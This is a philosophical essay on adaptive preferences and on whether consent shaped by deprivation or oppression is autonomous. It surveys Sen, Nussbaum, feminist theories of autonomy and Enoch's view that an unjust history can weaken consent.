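Most of these experiments lasted under an hour and concerned things people had no settled view about. Kanwal and Tran conclude from later research that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Brehm's students had probably never compared that toaster with that lamp. A half-point change in a toaster's rating is poor evidence about preferences as different as a woman's wish to run her own finances or a believer's attachment to a faith.

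Some of the small shifts last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate holiday destinations, make hypothetical choices between them, and rate them again immediately and two and a half to three years later. The choices still affected the final ratings. The sample was 39 undergraduates, according to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, and a change in how much someone likes the idea of a particular holiday is small even if it lasts.

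Nobody knows how such shifts add up. A year of daily conversation contains hundreds of small choices, and if each one made the next a little easier, a weak effect could turn into a firm preference. It is equally possible that the effects fade, or that people correct themselves when something important is at stake. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to an oppressive upbringing, so evidence about deep desires has to come from histories, interviews and comparisons between societies, where it is much harder to tell what caused what. A long study of people who use an assistant every day would be more feasible. Researchers would have to ask them not only whether they were satisfied, but also whether they would take back a task they had handed over if doing so were easy.

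## Why did Sen and Nussbaum distrust adapted preferences?

Experiments with toasters and art prints can't show how decades of hardship affect a person's wishes. The economist Amartya Sen approached that problem through the lives of poor women in India. While Elster asked whether the fox's preference was autonomous, Sen asked whether anyone can tell how well a deprived person's life is going from what she wants or how contented she feels.

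### Taking pleasure in small mercies

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argued that economists underestimate deprivation when they measure welfare by happiness or satisfied desires. People who have always been poor may not know that their society could be different, or may have given up hope that it will be. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small comforts and want only what seems feasible, since this spares them constant disappointment.

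Sen was partly answering writers who doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in traditional Indian families. They had observed that a rural woman, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer it by describing how her family was doing. Sen replied that women's views of themselves vary and can change quickly, for instance when they take paid work outside the home. Undernourishment also harms a woman whether or not she thinks of herself as having interests of her own. If she cares a great deal about her family's welfare and hardly considers her own, her attitude helps keep the household unequal.

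Sen built this last point into a theory of how families divide resources. Everyone in a household gains by cooperating, but they must still split the gains. In the usual bargaining models, the person who would be worse off if cooperation broke down gets the smaller share. He added that a person also tends to get a worse deal if she places little value on her own well-being, or if the others underrate what she contributes. So the modest wishes of the woman who goes hungry for her family may be a cause of her small portion as well as a result of it.

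### The widows of Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to the figures Sen published in the 1980s, 48.5 percent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. "Indifferent" health is the vaguer complaint and depends more on what a person expects. No widows reported it, but 45.6 percent of the widowers did.

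It is very hard to believe that the widows were nearly twenty times less likely to be unwell than the widowers. Sen thought they had come to accept poor health as normal. He may be right, but the answers alone can't prove it. Healthy widowers could remarry more easily than widows could, so the men who remained widowers may have been unusually frail. Some widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to say so. The answers also described health rather than preferences, and a widow who called her health good might still have welcomed medicine. The survey is good evidence that complaints are a poor measure of need, but weaker evidence that the widows' desires had changed.

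Later research supports the point about measurement. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that in Indian health surveys, wealthier people tend to report more illness than poorer people, although mortality figures suggest they are healthier. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so many of these people probably didn't know they had it, rather than having adapted to it. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used objective signs of disability and illness to study how people rate their own health, and found that the region a woman lived in generally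 affected her rating. Self-reports are still useful, since they also point out that such ratings help predict who will die.

Sen used population data as well as self-reports. He calculated that if India had had Africa's ratio of women to men, about 30 million more women would have been alive there. This figure is strong evidence of deprivation and doesn't depend on how women say they feel, but we can't tell from it whether the women who survived had stopped minding.

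### What people are able to do and be

Sen proposed measuring well-being by what a person can do and be. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in community life, and appearing in public without shame. He called such achievements "functionings" and a person's real opportunities to achieve them "capabilities". A rich man on a religious fast and a poor man with no food are equally hungry, but only the rich man has the capability to be well fed. An official using this approach would check whether a village has clean water before asking whether the villagers are satisfied.

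In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes two problems that adaptation causes for the capability approach too. If a community chooses democratically which capabilities matter, people brought up to expect little may leave out important ones. Someone may also pass up an opportunity because she thinks it is not for people like her. A researcher who counts only opportunities will record this as a free choice. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did.

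Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, observes that people often cite adaptation as a reason to prefer capabilities to utility but rarely discuss what it means for the capability approach itself. Clark has also argued that there is only limited evidence that poor people generally adapt in this way. That fits the German surveys in which people who fell into poverty stayed dissatisfied.

### Nussbaum's cases and her quarrel with Elster

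The philosopher Martha Nussbaum based her argument on women she had met in India, presenting it in *Women and Human Development* and again in the article *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with an abusive husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women have to put up with. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did the housework, and she did not protest any of it. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy.

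None of these women is much like the fox, who wanted the grapes and then stopped wanting them. Jayamma may never have wanted equal pay, because nothing in her life had suggested she could have it. Nussbaum therefore thought Elster's account left out the effects of lifelong habit.

Nussbaum also doubted that we can tell good adaptation from bad by how a desire changed. Breakey recounts her example of a child who wishes she could fly and grows out of it. Few people give up that wish deliberately, yet they are better off for it. In Nussbaum's view, it is fine to stop wanting to fly but not to stop wanting enough to eat, because food matters in a human life and flying doesn't. Elster could fairly reply that he was explaining autonomy, and that a desire for something worthless can be autonomous. But then his theory cannot identify, as Nussbaum wanted, the preferences that should count when a country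 chooses its basic political principles.

### Why better information is not enough

Nussbaum placed her view between two extremes. A subjective welfarist treats all existing preferences as equal for political purposes, and so has no grounds to criticise Jayamma's wages if Jayamma accepts them. A "platonist", in Nussbaum's sense, works out what is good without regard to what anyone wants, and so ignores what Jayamma has learned from her life.

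The obvious compromise is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of this, in which a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was calm.

The appeal to informed preferences works well for the village in Andhra Pradesh. After the programme, the women demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they protected their food from flies. A defender of this view can say that they would have wanted these things all along if they had known what dirty water does and what a government can supply, so nobody had to repair their desires.

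Jayamma's case is harder, because she already knew that the kiln paid men more. According to Nussbaum, she lacked the idea of herself as a person with rights that her employer could violate. If Harsanyi does not count that idea as information, a fully informed Jayamma might still accept her wages. If he does, he has put a moral claim about equality into a supposedly neutral test. He also excluded malicious preferences, however well informed, which is another moral judgement. Nussbaum concluded that any acceptable procedure for correcting preferences contains so many values that it amounts to a theory of what is good, and that it is better to start openly with such a theory.

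This is a strong argument against anyone who claims the test is neutral. It is weaker against someone who admits to a few moral assumptions, such as that people are equals, because those assumptions are far less controversial than a full account of a good life.

Nussbaum wants every government to guarantee each citizen ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. This list provides a basis for saying that Jayamma lacks something important even if Jayamma doesn't mind. Desires still helped Nussbaum draw up the list, and they lend it limited support. She notes, for instance, that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and would not go back. Their approval counts for something, even though the programme had changed them.

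### The charge of paternalism

Critics accuse feminists who challenge women's existing desires of being totalitarian. They ask what right an outsider has to tell women what is good for them, and whether raising their consciousness is just a form of brainwashing. Nussbaum answers that her political goal is capability, so a government must make it possible for people to eat well but must not stop anyone from fasting. She also argues that leaving desires alone may not protect freedom, because tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for freedom.

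The first answer addresses the fear that governments will force people to live well, but it is still insulting to have a stranger decide that one's contentment is a mistake. Nussbaum admits that her list rests on a demanding idea of choice, which emphasises critical reasoning and doesn't fit the way many people live.

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to reduce this risk while still judging preferences by whether they are good for people. As Robeyns explains, Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she probably would not have formed it in better conditions. This definition is broader than the strict sense because no particular option has to be missing. It also doesn't require the preference to be nonautonomous.

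Khader warns of three mistakes that outsiders make when they apply such a definition. They may blame a woman's psychology for what is really a lack of options, as they would if Jayamma kept quiet only because she needed the job. They may overlook a trade-off, such as accepting less food to keep a family's support. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Khader therefore recommends that development workers who suspect adaptation first talk with the people concerned about how the preference affects their lives, and then look for a strategy for change with them. The two sides are still unequal, because the worker decides whose preferences to question, but the women get a chance to show that the worker has misunderstood them.

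In a 2009 article on disability, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes showed how badly outsiders can misjudge whether a preference is adapted. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are and would not take a cure. Others often dismiss this as adaptation, on the grounds that people in a bad situation naturally learn to like it. Barnes objected that this assumes the point in dispute, that being disabled is bad for a person apart from how society treats her. By the same reasoning, a bigot could dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay.

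Barnes's objection applies less well to the malnourished villagers, because malnutrition shortens lives and weakens bodies whatever anyone thinks of it. Her objection is also compatible with cases like the colostomy patients, who say they would rather live without the bag. It is strongest where people would refuse the change even if it were easy, and where the only evidence against them is an outsider's idea of a good life.

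### Adaptation as good sense

Breakey goes further and defends much adaptation as wise. He calls it "Hellenistic", after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that it is foolish to cling to desires one cannot satisfy. Such desires bring disappointment and anxiety, and they take time and effort away from achievable goals. Giving them up may also lead people to consider what is worth having. Breakey thinks the change is reasonable even when people make it without much deliberation, as they do when they get over a former lover.

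Breakey thinks much of what troubles Sen and Nussbaum is really resignation. A person who has learned that nothing she does makes any difference may stop acting on her desires without losing them. Or others may teach her that her happiness doesn't matter, so she still wants things but no longer thinks her wanting them gives anyone a reason to act. Either description could fit Jayamma better than the story of the fox. Breakey also suggests that where people become helpless instead of adapting, they may have reached the limit of what human beings can do without, which would give Nussbaum some evidence for her list.

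Sen himself said that limiting one's desires to what one can expect to get can be sensible, so he and Breakey disagree less than it may seem. A woman can be wise to stop longing for a doctor who will never come, but an official can still be wrong to conclude from this that her village doesn't need one. Breakey accepts something close to this. He would respect such preferences in a person's own life but be cautious about relying on them in politics.

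### A poor guide to welfare can still support valid consent

Sen and Nussbaum gave good reasons to think that an adapted preference can be a poor guide to a person's welfare. To conclude that consent based on such a preference is defective, we would also have to assume that consent is valid only if the preference behind it is a good guide to the person's welfare.

That premise is false. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger accepts pain and risk for no medical benefit, and her informed agreement is still valid. Her preference is a poor guide to her own welfare because she is trying to help someone else. Sen's distinction between well-being and agency accounts for such cases, since people have goals other than their own well-being and can achieve them while becoming worse off.

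The same is true of preferences with a bad history. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents, hoping to make a fortune, forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood. As an adult, she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Suppose tennis is also ruining her knees and she would be better off swimming. Her love of tennis is then a poor guide to her physical welfare, and coercion produced it. Yet a new coach who trains her at her request does not seem to wrong her, while one who dragged her onto the court would.

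The same holds for refusals, such as when a patient turns down an operation every doctor recommends. If one of the Singur widows had said she was well and declined a free examination, a doctor could reasonably have doubted her report, but forcing the examination on her would still have wronged her.

Consent can also be defective even when the preference behind it is an excellent guide to welfare. In the savings case, the assistant may well manage the woman's money better than she did, and she may sleep better too. These benefits would not correct any flaw in how the company obtained her agreement.

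Consent based on adapted preferences may still be unsound. The same upbringing can distort a woman's view of her own welfare and weaken her consent, but showing the second takes a separate argument. For example, it is doubtful that Jayamma consented to unequal pay at all, because she did not know that she had any claim to give up. That doubt is about her understanding of her rights, so it would remain even if the low wages had been good for her.

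## How can oppression shape desire, and is the result still one's own?

Arguments that a bad upbringing weakens a woman's consent usually rely on autonomy. If consent exists so that people can run their own lives, a woman's agreement may do little to serve that purpose when it rests on a desire that isn't really her own. Feminist philosophers have worked on this problem for decades and still disagree.

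Much of their argument concerns the woman who eats too little so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Suppose she has thought about it and wholeheartedly approves, and no part of her would rather eat. Khader mentions an elderly Javanese woman who remembered hearing as a child that women had to discipline themselves because they were superior to men, who couldn't. A woman raised with that idea might well be proud of going hungry.

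### How an upbringing changes what people want

Some of the pressure consists of ordinary rewards and penalties. If relatives praise a girl for leaving food for her brothers and scold her for taking a second helping, she may eventually stop wanting one.

Girls may also see very few ways for a woman to live. Natalie Stoljar, in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), quotes a journalist who visited a Bible-study group for teenage girls. The teacher had them hold hands, march in a circle and recite that their husbands would be the heads of their households. One girl's friends called her the "future president", which suggests she still had other ambitions. But a girl who has only met wives who defer to their husbands may find it hard to imagine being a wife who doesn't.

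Other people's contempt can lower a woman's sense of her own worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes an example from the philosopher Paul Benson, in which an excitable, passionate woman is married to a doctor who treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him and the science he cites, so she comes to believe she is incompetent.

Finally, people take on a norm as their own and apply it to themselves without prompting. Sandra Bartky described this in *Femininity and Domination* (1990), using what she called the fashion–beauty complex. Benson's example is a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad because she lacks "the right look" and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. She feels real pleasure when she gets it right. Bartky called such pleasures "repressive satisfactions" because they attach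 a woman to the system that made her feel inadequate.

Ann Cudd, in *Analyzing Oppression* (2006), calls desires shaped by oppression "deformed desires". Oppressed people come to want what oppresses them, and turn away from things they would otherwise want or even need. Cudd means that people want particular social roles that keep them subordinate, not that they want oppression as such.

She also shows how sensible choices can maintain the pressure. When men earn more than women, a couple with a baby will be better off if the mother is the one who stays at home. As many couples do this, employers and neighbours come to see women as unpaid carers, women's job prospects get worse, and the next couple has more reason to do the same. The cycle doesn't require anyone to have deformed desires, but children who grow up in it see mostly mothers at home.

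Philosophers support these claims mainly with examples, and it is hard to say how often each process works as they describe. Stoljar cites a magazine article about an American town where a factory closed and many men lost their jobs. In several families the wife became the main earner, yet both spouses still regarded the husband as head of the household. A magazine article about a few families is weak evidence, but it suggests that such norms can outlast the incentives that once supported them.

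Like Nussbaum, Anita Superson doubts that better information is enough to correct such desires. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), she adds a moral condition under which a desire is irrational if someone who appreciated her own equal worth would not adopt it.

Susan Babbitt makes a related point about the Deferential Wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill. This woman wears the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. When she forms interests of her own, she counts them as less important than his. Babbitt thinks she would still defer even with complete information, excellent reasoning and a vivid sense of how each possible life would go, because servility is part of who she takes herself to be. To stop deferring, she would need something more like a conversion. But people can also convert to servility, and Babbitt can say which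 conversion is an improvement only by relying on a view of what is really in a woman's interests.

### Is the self-denying wife's desire her own?

On procedural accounts, a desire is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever the desire is for. Many feminists like these accounts because they leave women free to value care, dependence or religious tradition. On substantive accounts, the content of the desire or the person's social position matters too. Weakly substantive accounts allow any desire but require certain attitudes toward oneself, such as self-respect.

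Harry Frankfurt's procedural account relies on higher-order desires and holds that a desire is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes a classic illustration, in which Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, although Knobe disputes the lesson usually drawn from this. The self-denying wife wholeheartedly identifies with her desire, so it is her own on Frankfurt's account.

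Enoch finds this hard to accept. He thinks that if no part of her resists, she is less autonomous than a woman who is torn. Frankfurt could reply that if no part of her objects, then no hidden self is being overruled, and the wrong must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the unfair division of food. Enoch calls this picture depressing, since oppression would have succeeded completely, but that is a weak argument against it. Manipulation is a more serious problem for Frankfurt, because a hypnotist could implant a desire along with wholehearted approval of it, and the company in the savings case might do the same more slowly.

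On John Christman's procedural account, whether a desire is autonomous depends partly on its history. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In 2009 he proposed that she must be able to reflect on how she acquired the desire without feeling alienated from it, that is, without rejecting it in judgment or emotion. The wife probably passes both tests. Benson objected that when someone has absorbed a norm this deeply, we should not expect her to resist it. The wife may think her mother was right to teach her to eat last.

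Christman also requires that the person's reflection has not been distorted, for example by manipulation or by a lack of minimal education or exposure to alternatives. Stoljar thinks this condition could exclude many deformed desires. It might exclude the wife's, if she grew up never hearing that a woman may eat her fill. But Stoljar argues that deciding how much education is enough and which alternatives count takes a moral judgment, so the account is no longer neutral.

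In his chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Christman compares four women. Abby, a keen runner, is paralysed in a car accident and eventually makes a new life as a writer. Bernice has a similar accident, never adjusts, and turns to alcohol. Kaew leaves Thailand for what she thinks is a factory job in Japan, and has to work in a brothel for four years to pay off a debt. She then stays, becomes a manager, and helps to traffic other women. Irina is trapped in the same way but never stops planning to escape. Adapting seems to restore Abby's autonomy but deprive Kaew of hers.

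For Christman, what matters is whether a woman acts from a conception of herself that she finds worth having. He thinks injustice does not in itself matter, although the obvious explanation of the difference between Kaew and Abby is that Kaew suffered an injustice and Abby had an accident. Kaew might meet his test if she thinks of herself as a survivor who supports her family. Similarly, the self-denying wife is autonomous if she sees herself as a devoted mother with admirable self-control, but not if she eats little because she thinks she hardly matters.

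Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, that people use to find out what they are like, decide what to become, and act on that decision. Her account is procedural, although she thinks the skills depend on self-respect. If the wife is very good at feeding a family on a small budget but cannot picture a different marriage, Meyers would regard her as autonomous in particular decisions but not in the direction of her life.

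Meyers discusses education programmes about female genital cutting, one of which invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. A similar programme would fairly test the wife's desire. If she practised imagining other lives and still chose to go hungry, Meyers would find it hard to deny that the choice was hers.

The doctor's wife in Benson's example can reason well, so he concluded in 1994 that reasoning skills are not enough. A person must also regard herself as competent and worthy to answer for what she does. His account is therefore weakly substantive, but it may not exclude the self-denying wife, because a woman who believes that her hunger proves women's superiority has plenty of self-worth. Stoljar raises the same difficulty about the student, who may feel able to answer for herself by the fashion industry's standards.

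Andrea Westlund treats autonomy as a disposition to answer for one's commitments when others challenge them. The Deferential Wife probably lacks it, since any reasons she gives will be her husband's. Westlund also imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. Only one of them takes critics seriously and replies to them, and Westlund counts her as autonomous even if the critics never persuade her. The self-denying wife will defend her sacrifice to anyone, so she probably passes too. Westlund's account is neutral about content because it doesn't require any particular answer. But an upbringing that can instil a desire can also teach a woman to defend it well.

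Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances, not her psychology. If the Deferential Wife has no money of her own and would lose her children by leaving, other people control the most important parts of her life, and she is not autonomous whatever she wants. Oshana says she lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, a released prisoner who longs to go back to prison is autonomous, as long as he can think competently and now controls his life. Her account is substantive because it includes social position, though it does not rule out any desire for its content.

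Christman's counterexample is Charity Bowery, who was enslaved in North Carolina and was determined to buy her children's freedom, while her owner sold them one after another. She had almost none of the power Oshana requires, but Christman thinks she kept a minimal autonomy that slavery destroyed in some other people. Oshana can reply that by autonomy she means control over a whole life, which slavery did take from Bowery. Both seem right, but they are describing different kinds of autonomy.

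In a 2000 article, Stoljar gave the name "feminist intuition" to the idea that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. She argued that only a strongly substantive account, on which some desires are nonautonomous because of their content, could explain this intuition. On this view, the wife's desire is not her own because it rests on the false idea that a woman's needs count for less. Stoljar has since said that the account need not depend on content.

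Enoch asks instead whether injustice shaped the desire, and gives two reasons to doubt that the desire's content is the problem. First, a woman might make the same sacrifice out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects it of her, and her desire would seem to be her own. Second, if someone used unjust means to turn a bad preference into a good one, the new preference would be admirable but not autonomous. Stoljar's original view can accommodate the first example, since no oppressive norm motivates the woman, but the second is harder to explain by looking at content.

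| Account | Type | Is the self-denying wife's desire autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | procedural | Yes |
| Christman | procedural | Probably, unless her upbringing distorted her reflection |
| Meyers | procedural, but requires self-respect | Only if she has the skills to imagine and choose another life |
| Benson | weakly substantive | Yes, if she thinks herself worthy to answer for her conduct |
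| Westlund | neutral about content | Yes, if she answers her critics for herself |
| Oshana | substantive (social position) | No, if others control the main parts of her life |
| Stoljar in 2000 | substantive (content) | No |

The main disagreement is over whether anything outside the wife's own point of view can count against her autonomy. Further facts about her won't settle it, because Frankfurt's verdict would be the same even if her husband would beat her for eating more, as long as she still wholeheartedly approved, and Oshana's would be the same however proud she was.

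Catriona Mackenzie has suggested that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy. These are having the freedom and opportunities to direct one's life, having the skills to do so, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. The wife may have the skills and regard herself as entitled to use them, but lack the opportunities. This helps explain the disagreement, but a theory of consent still has to specify which of the three a valid agreement requires.

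### Bargaining with patriarchy

Uma Narayan thinks the discussion of adaptive preferences tends to misdescribe the women it is about. In her view, many of them know a practice's disadvantages and accept it for what they get in return, so they are not "dupes of patriarchy". This is an old idea in feminist social science, and the phrase "bargaining with patriarchy" goes back at least to Kandiyoti's 1988 article of that name.

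Narayan describes a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledged that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also valued the modesty that veiling expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. They could not keep the benefits and refuse the rest, so they had to judge the practices as a whole.

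Vasanti, a woman Nussbaum describes, stayed with an abusive husband. Harriet Baber argues that this doesn't show she had come to prefer being beaten, because her only alternative was to have nowhere to live. Baber thinks Vasanti would have readily taken a better option. If so, her preference never adapted, and anything wrong with her consent to the marriage would come from her lack of decent alternatives, not from how she acquired her desires.

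Baber also discusses Srey Mom, a Cambodian prostitute whose freedom a journalist bought from a brothel owner. She went home to her village but later returned to prostitution. Baber accepts that her preference for returning was real and stable, since she had grown to like the jewellery and phone that came with the work. But Baber doubts that anyone can say it was against her interests, given her other options.

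Unlike a woman who eats little as part of a bargain, the self-denying wife doesn't regard her hunger as a loss. An outsider could easily miss the difference, because a wife who eats little to avoid a quarrel might tell a visitor that she is happy to do it, especially if her husband is listening.

Stoljar replies that weighing costs and benefits shows rationality, which is only one part of autonomy. A man who hands his wallet to a robber has weighed his options correctly. Narayan can accept that example because she excludes outright coercion. Otherwise, she would count the choices of any adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments as autonomous. That low standard suits one of Narayan's main concerns, limiting what the state may do to people. It is less helpful for deciding whether a husband may rely on his wife's agreement, because almost every adult meets it.

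Many of these writers also think it insulting to tell a competent woman that her deepest values are not her own. Herr, in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, tests the theories of Oshana and Westlund against the women's mosque movement in Egypt. Its members defend nonliberal religious values and work hard to live by them, so it would be odd to call them passive. Khader also fears that governments may feel free to coerce people whose choices don't count as autonomous.

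Stoljar answers that a woman can lack autonomy in one respect and still plan, reason and control herself as well as anyone. A lack of autonomy also doesn't justify force, because coercing her would further reduce the autonomy the policy was meant to protect. But Stoljar agrees that critics should drop words like "deformed", which suggest that the fault lies in the woman's mind rather than her society.

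This answers the worry about coercion well, but it only partly answers the charge of insult. That charge is much more serious when critics question only the desires of poor or foreign women than when they apply the same standard to everyone. Bartky and Benson wrote about women in rich Western countries, and few people find it insulting to say that advertising shapes what wealthy men want.

### What is consent worth between unequals?

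Some feminists have drawn more radical conclusions about consent. In *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989), the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that rape law treats consent as a woman's control over sex, although women often have little control. Where men hold most of the power, a woman may go along with sex because refusing is dangerous or useless, or because she has learned to expect it. Her consent may then be hard to tell from submission. In 2016 MacKinnon proposed that the law define rape by force instead of by the absence of consent, and count the exploitation of inequality as force.

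Carole Pateman, a political theorist, argued in *Women and Consent* (1980) that consent means nothing unless a person can also refuse. Her plainest example was the long-standing English legal rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because she had consented permanently at the wedding. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman added that even a free agreement can create subordination. A worker or a wife cannot provide her services without being present herself, so the other party gains the right to give her orders.

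In *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008), Clare Chambers argued that an inequality can be unjust even when people choose it. She was most suspicious of choices that disadvantage the people who make them and that social norms press on one group, such as the choice to have breast implants. She thought the state might sometimes be justified in prohibiting a practice that is seriously harmful and that people follow only because of an unjust norm.

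A common reply to MacKinnon is that if inequality made consent worthless, women could not meaningfully say either yes or no. A woman who wanted sex with her husband would be in the same position as one who didn't, though the difference matters greatly to both women. MacKinnon has denied holding that all heterosexual sex is rape, and her proposal about force would allow this distinction. But courts would then have to decide which inequalities a man had exploited, and they might end up asking whether the woman had been free to refuse.

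Defenders of consent can more easily accept Pateman's point about refusal, because they can use it to work out what real consent requires. When the House of Lords abolished the marital rape exemption in England in 1991, wives gained a power to refuse that the law had denied them. Her argument about subordination is harder to answer by improving consent, since it applies even when both parties agree freely. Defenders can limit what a contract of subordination allows and make it easy to leave, but one party will still have some right to give the other orders.

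Chambers's argument is compatible with much of the ordinary view of consent, because the justice of a practice is a separate matter from whether one person has wronged another. A surgeon who gives a woman the implants she asked for has not assaulted her, even if it is unjust that so many women feel they need them. Likewise, the self-denying wife's agreement may mean that her husband is not stealing her food, but it doesn't prove that the household divides its food fairly.

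## When does an unjust history weaken consent?

When a wife agrees to give up food so that her husband can eat it, whether her agreement gives him permission depends partly on why consent permits anything. Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy matters, so an agreement loses some of its force when the preference behind it isn't fully autonomous. He thinks an unjust history can make a preference less autonomous, and so weaken consent, even if the person now approves of the preference wholeheartedly.

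### Two kinds of autonomy

Enoch calls a person autonomous if she is largely the author of her own life story. He doesn't analyse the idea much further, and uses contrasts to show its appeal. One person stumbles into a career and never really chooses it, even in retrospect. A cult member follows the leader's detailed rules exactly and never questions them. Their lives may contain much good, but they have done little to shape them.

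Enoch divides autonomy into two values. Nonalienation is living by values and commitments that are truly one's own, and sovereignty is having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide. The two usually go together, but not always. Suppose a man has resolved to give up gambling but keeps giving in, so his brother takes away his bank card. The man gains nonalienation because his life now fits his deepest commitments better, but he loses some sovereignty because his brother has overruled him about his own money.

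The self-denying wife has the opposite problem. She has the last word on what she eats, and Enoch thinks that overriding her choice might well violate her sovereignty. But he thinks she lacks nonalienation, because she is committed to going hungry only because other people wronged her. She can lack nonalienation in his sense even if she feels entirely at home with her preference.

Sovereignty and nonalienation both help to explain consent. Being sovereign over something is almost the same as having the power to permit others to use it. Nonalienation is part of why that power matters, since people use it to live by what they care about. So if the wife's preference is not truly hers, nonalienation no longer gives a reason to honour her consent, but her sovereignty still does.

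### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch doesn't think that adapting a preference to a closed option is enough to weaken consent. The teenager who could not become a composer came to prefer philosophy because she would be unhappy if she went on wanting music. That is a fact about the desire itself, whereas a good reason for the change would be a fact about philosophy or music. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone pays you to believe it. The payment is a reason to have the belief, but not evidence that it is true. He concludes that her preference is somewhat irrational but may still be entirely her own. If she lets a friend take away her musical instruments, the friend isn't stealing them.

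Now suppose that someone lied to her about her talent, or deprived her of the chance to study music. She ends up with the same preference and makes her friend the same offer. Enoch thinks her permission may then lack its full force even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie, although a friend who knew nothing about it may not be at fault for accepting. He changes the fable in a similar way. If the fox had a right to the grapes, and Aesop put them out of reach because he needed a story, the fox's new dislike of grapes would have an autonomy deficit that it doesn't have in the original.

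Enoch's general claim is that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it "in the appropriate way". He thinks someone who acts on such a preference is more like a pawn in another person's game than the author of her life, though he admits that he is relying on the strength of this intuition. He also argues against the main alternative, which is to list the influences that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, in morally neutral terms. He doubts that anyone can say what counts as coercion without deciding what people are entitled to, and he argues that a list would not explain why those influences undermine autonomy and others don't.

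On this view, a deficit can result from injustice, but also from a false belief or from a conflict between what a person wants and what she wants to want.

The words "in the appropriate way" are meant to exclude cases like this one. A kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with a piano and not much else. The man comes to love playing and keeps playing after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and led to his love of the piano, but it would be odd to say that this love isn't his own. Enoch argues that the injustice was incidental, because a deficit arises only if the way the preference forms is sensitive to the fact that the circumstances are unjust. He concedes that this doesn't fully clarify the matter and that he is relying on people to recognise a deviant causal chain when they see one.

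How far a preference falls short of full autonomy depends on how serious the injustice behind it was and how much that injustice contributed compared with everything else in its history. This partly answers the worry that, on a demanding theory of justice, hardly anyone's preferences would be autonomous. Enoch accepts that many preferences might then be less than fully autonomous, but he regards this as a sad fact about politics, not a fault in his theory.

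Finally, a person can make a preference her own after it has formed. Suppose the wife learns how her upbringing worked, understands why it was unjust, and still endorses going without. Her preference may then become autonomous. Enoch adds that her motives for endorsing it must not themselves have an autonomy deficit. This requirement sensibly guards against approval that her upbringing also instilled, but it may be very hard to meet. If her upbringing formed her whole outlook, she may have no motives that it didn't affect.

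### Weak consent and interference

By itself, a deficit only weakens one of the usual reasons not to interfere, without giving anyone a reason to interfere. Enoch supports this by comparing interference with help. People often have reason to help a friend with a rather ill-conceived project because it is the friend's life. That reason seems weaker if the friend wants the project only because others have treated him unjustly. If so, the matching reason to leave him alone is probably weaker too.

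Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and puts several limits on it. State intervention often fails and has serious drawbacks. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether injustice changed what a woman wants or only left her with bad options. People who disagree deeply about justice also have to live together. If officials refuse to accept a Mormon woman's word that she wants to become a man's third wife, they violate her sovereignty over one of the most personal decisions she will ever make, even if her preference has a deficit.

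She may also have no deficit. Suppose she would rather be a third wife than stay unmarried in her community, but would prefer a monogamous marriage if her community offered one. Enoch says she consents to this marriage *rather than* to none. She does not consent to having only those two options, so nobody can cite her wedding as approval of the community's rules. Taking away the option she prefers would make things worse for her.

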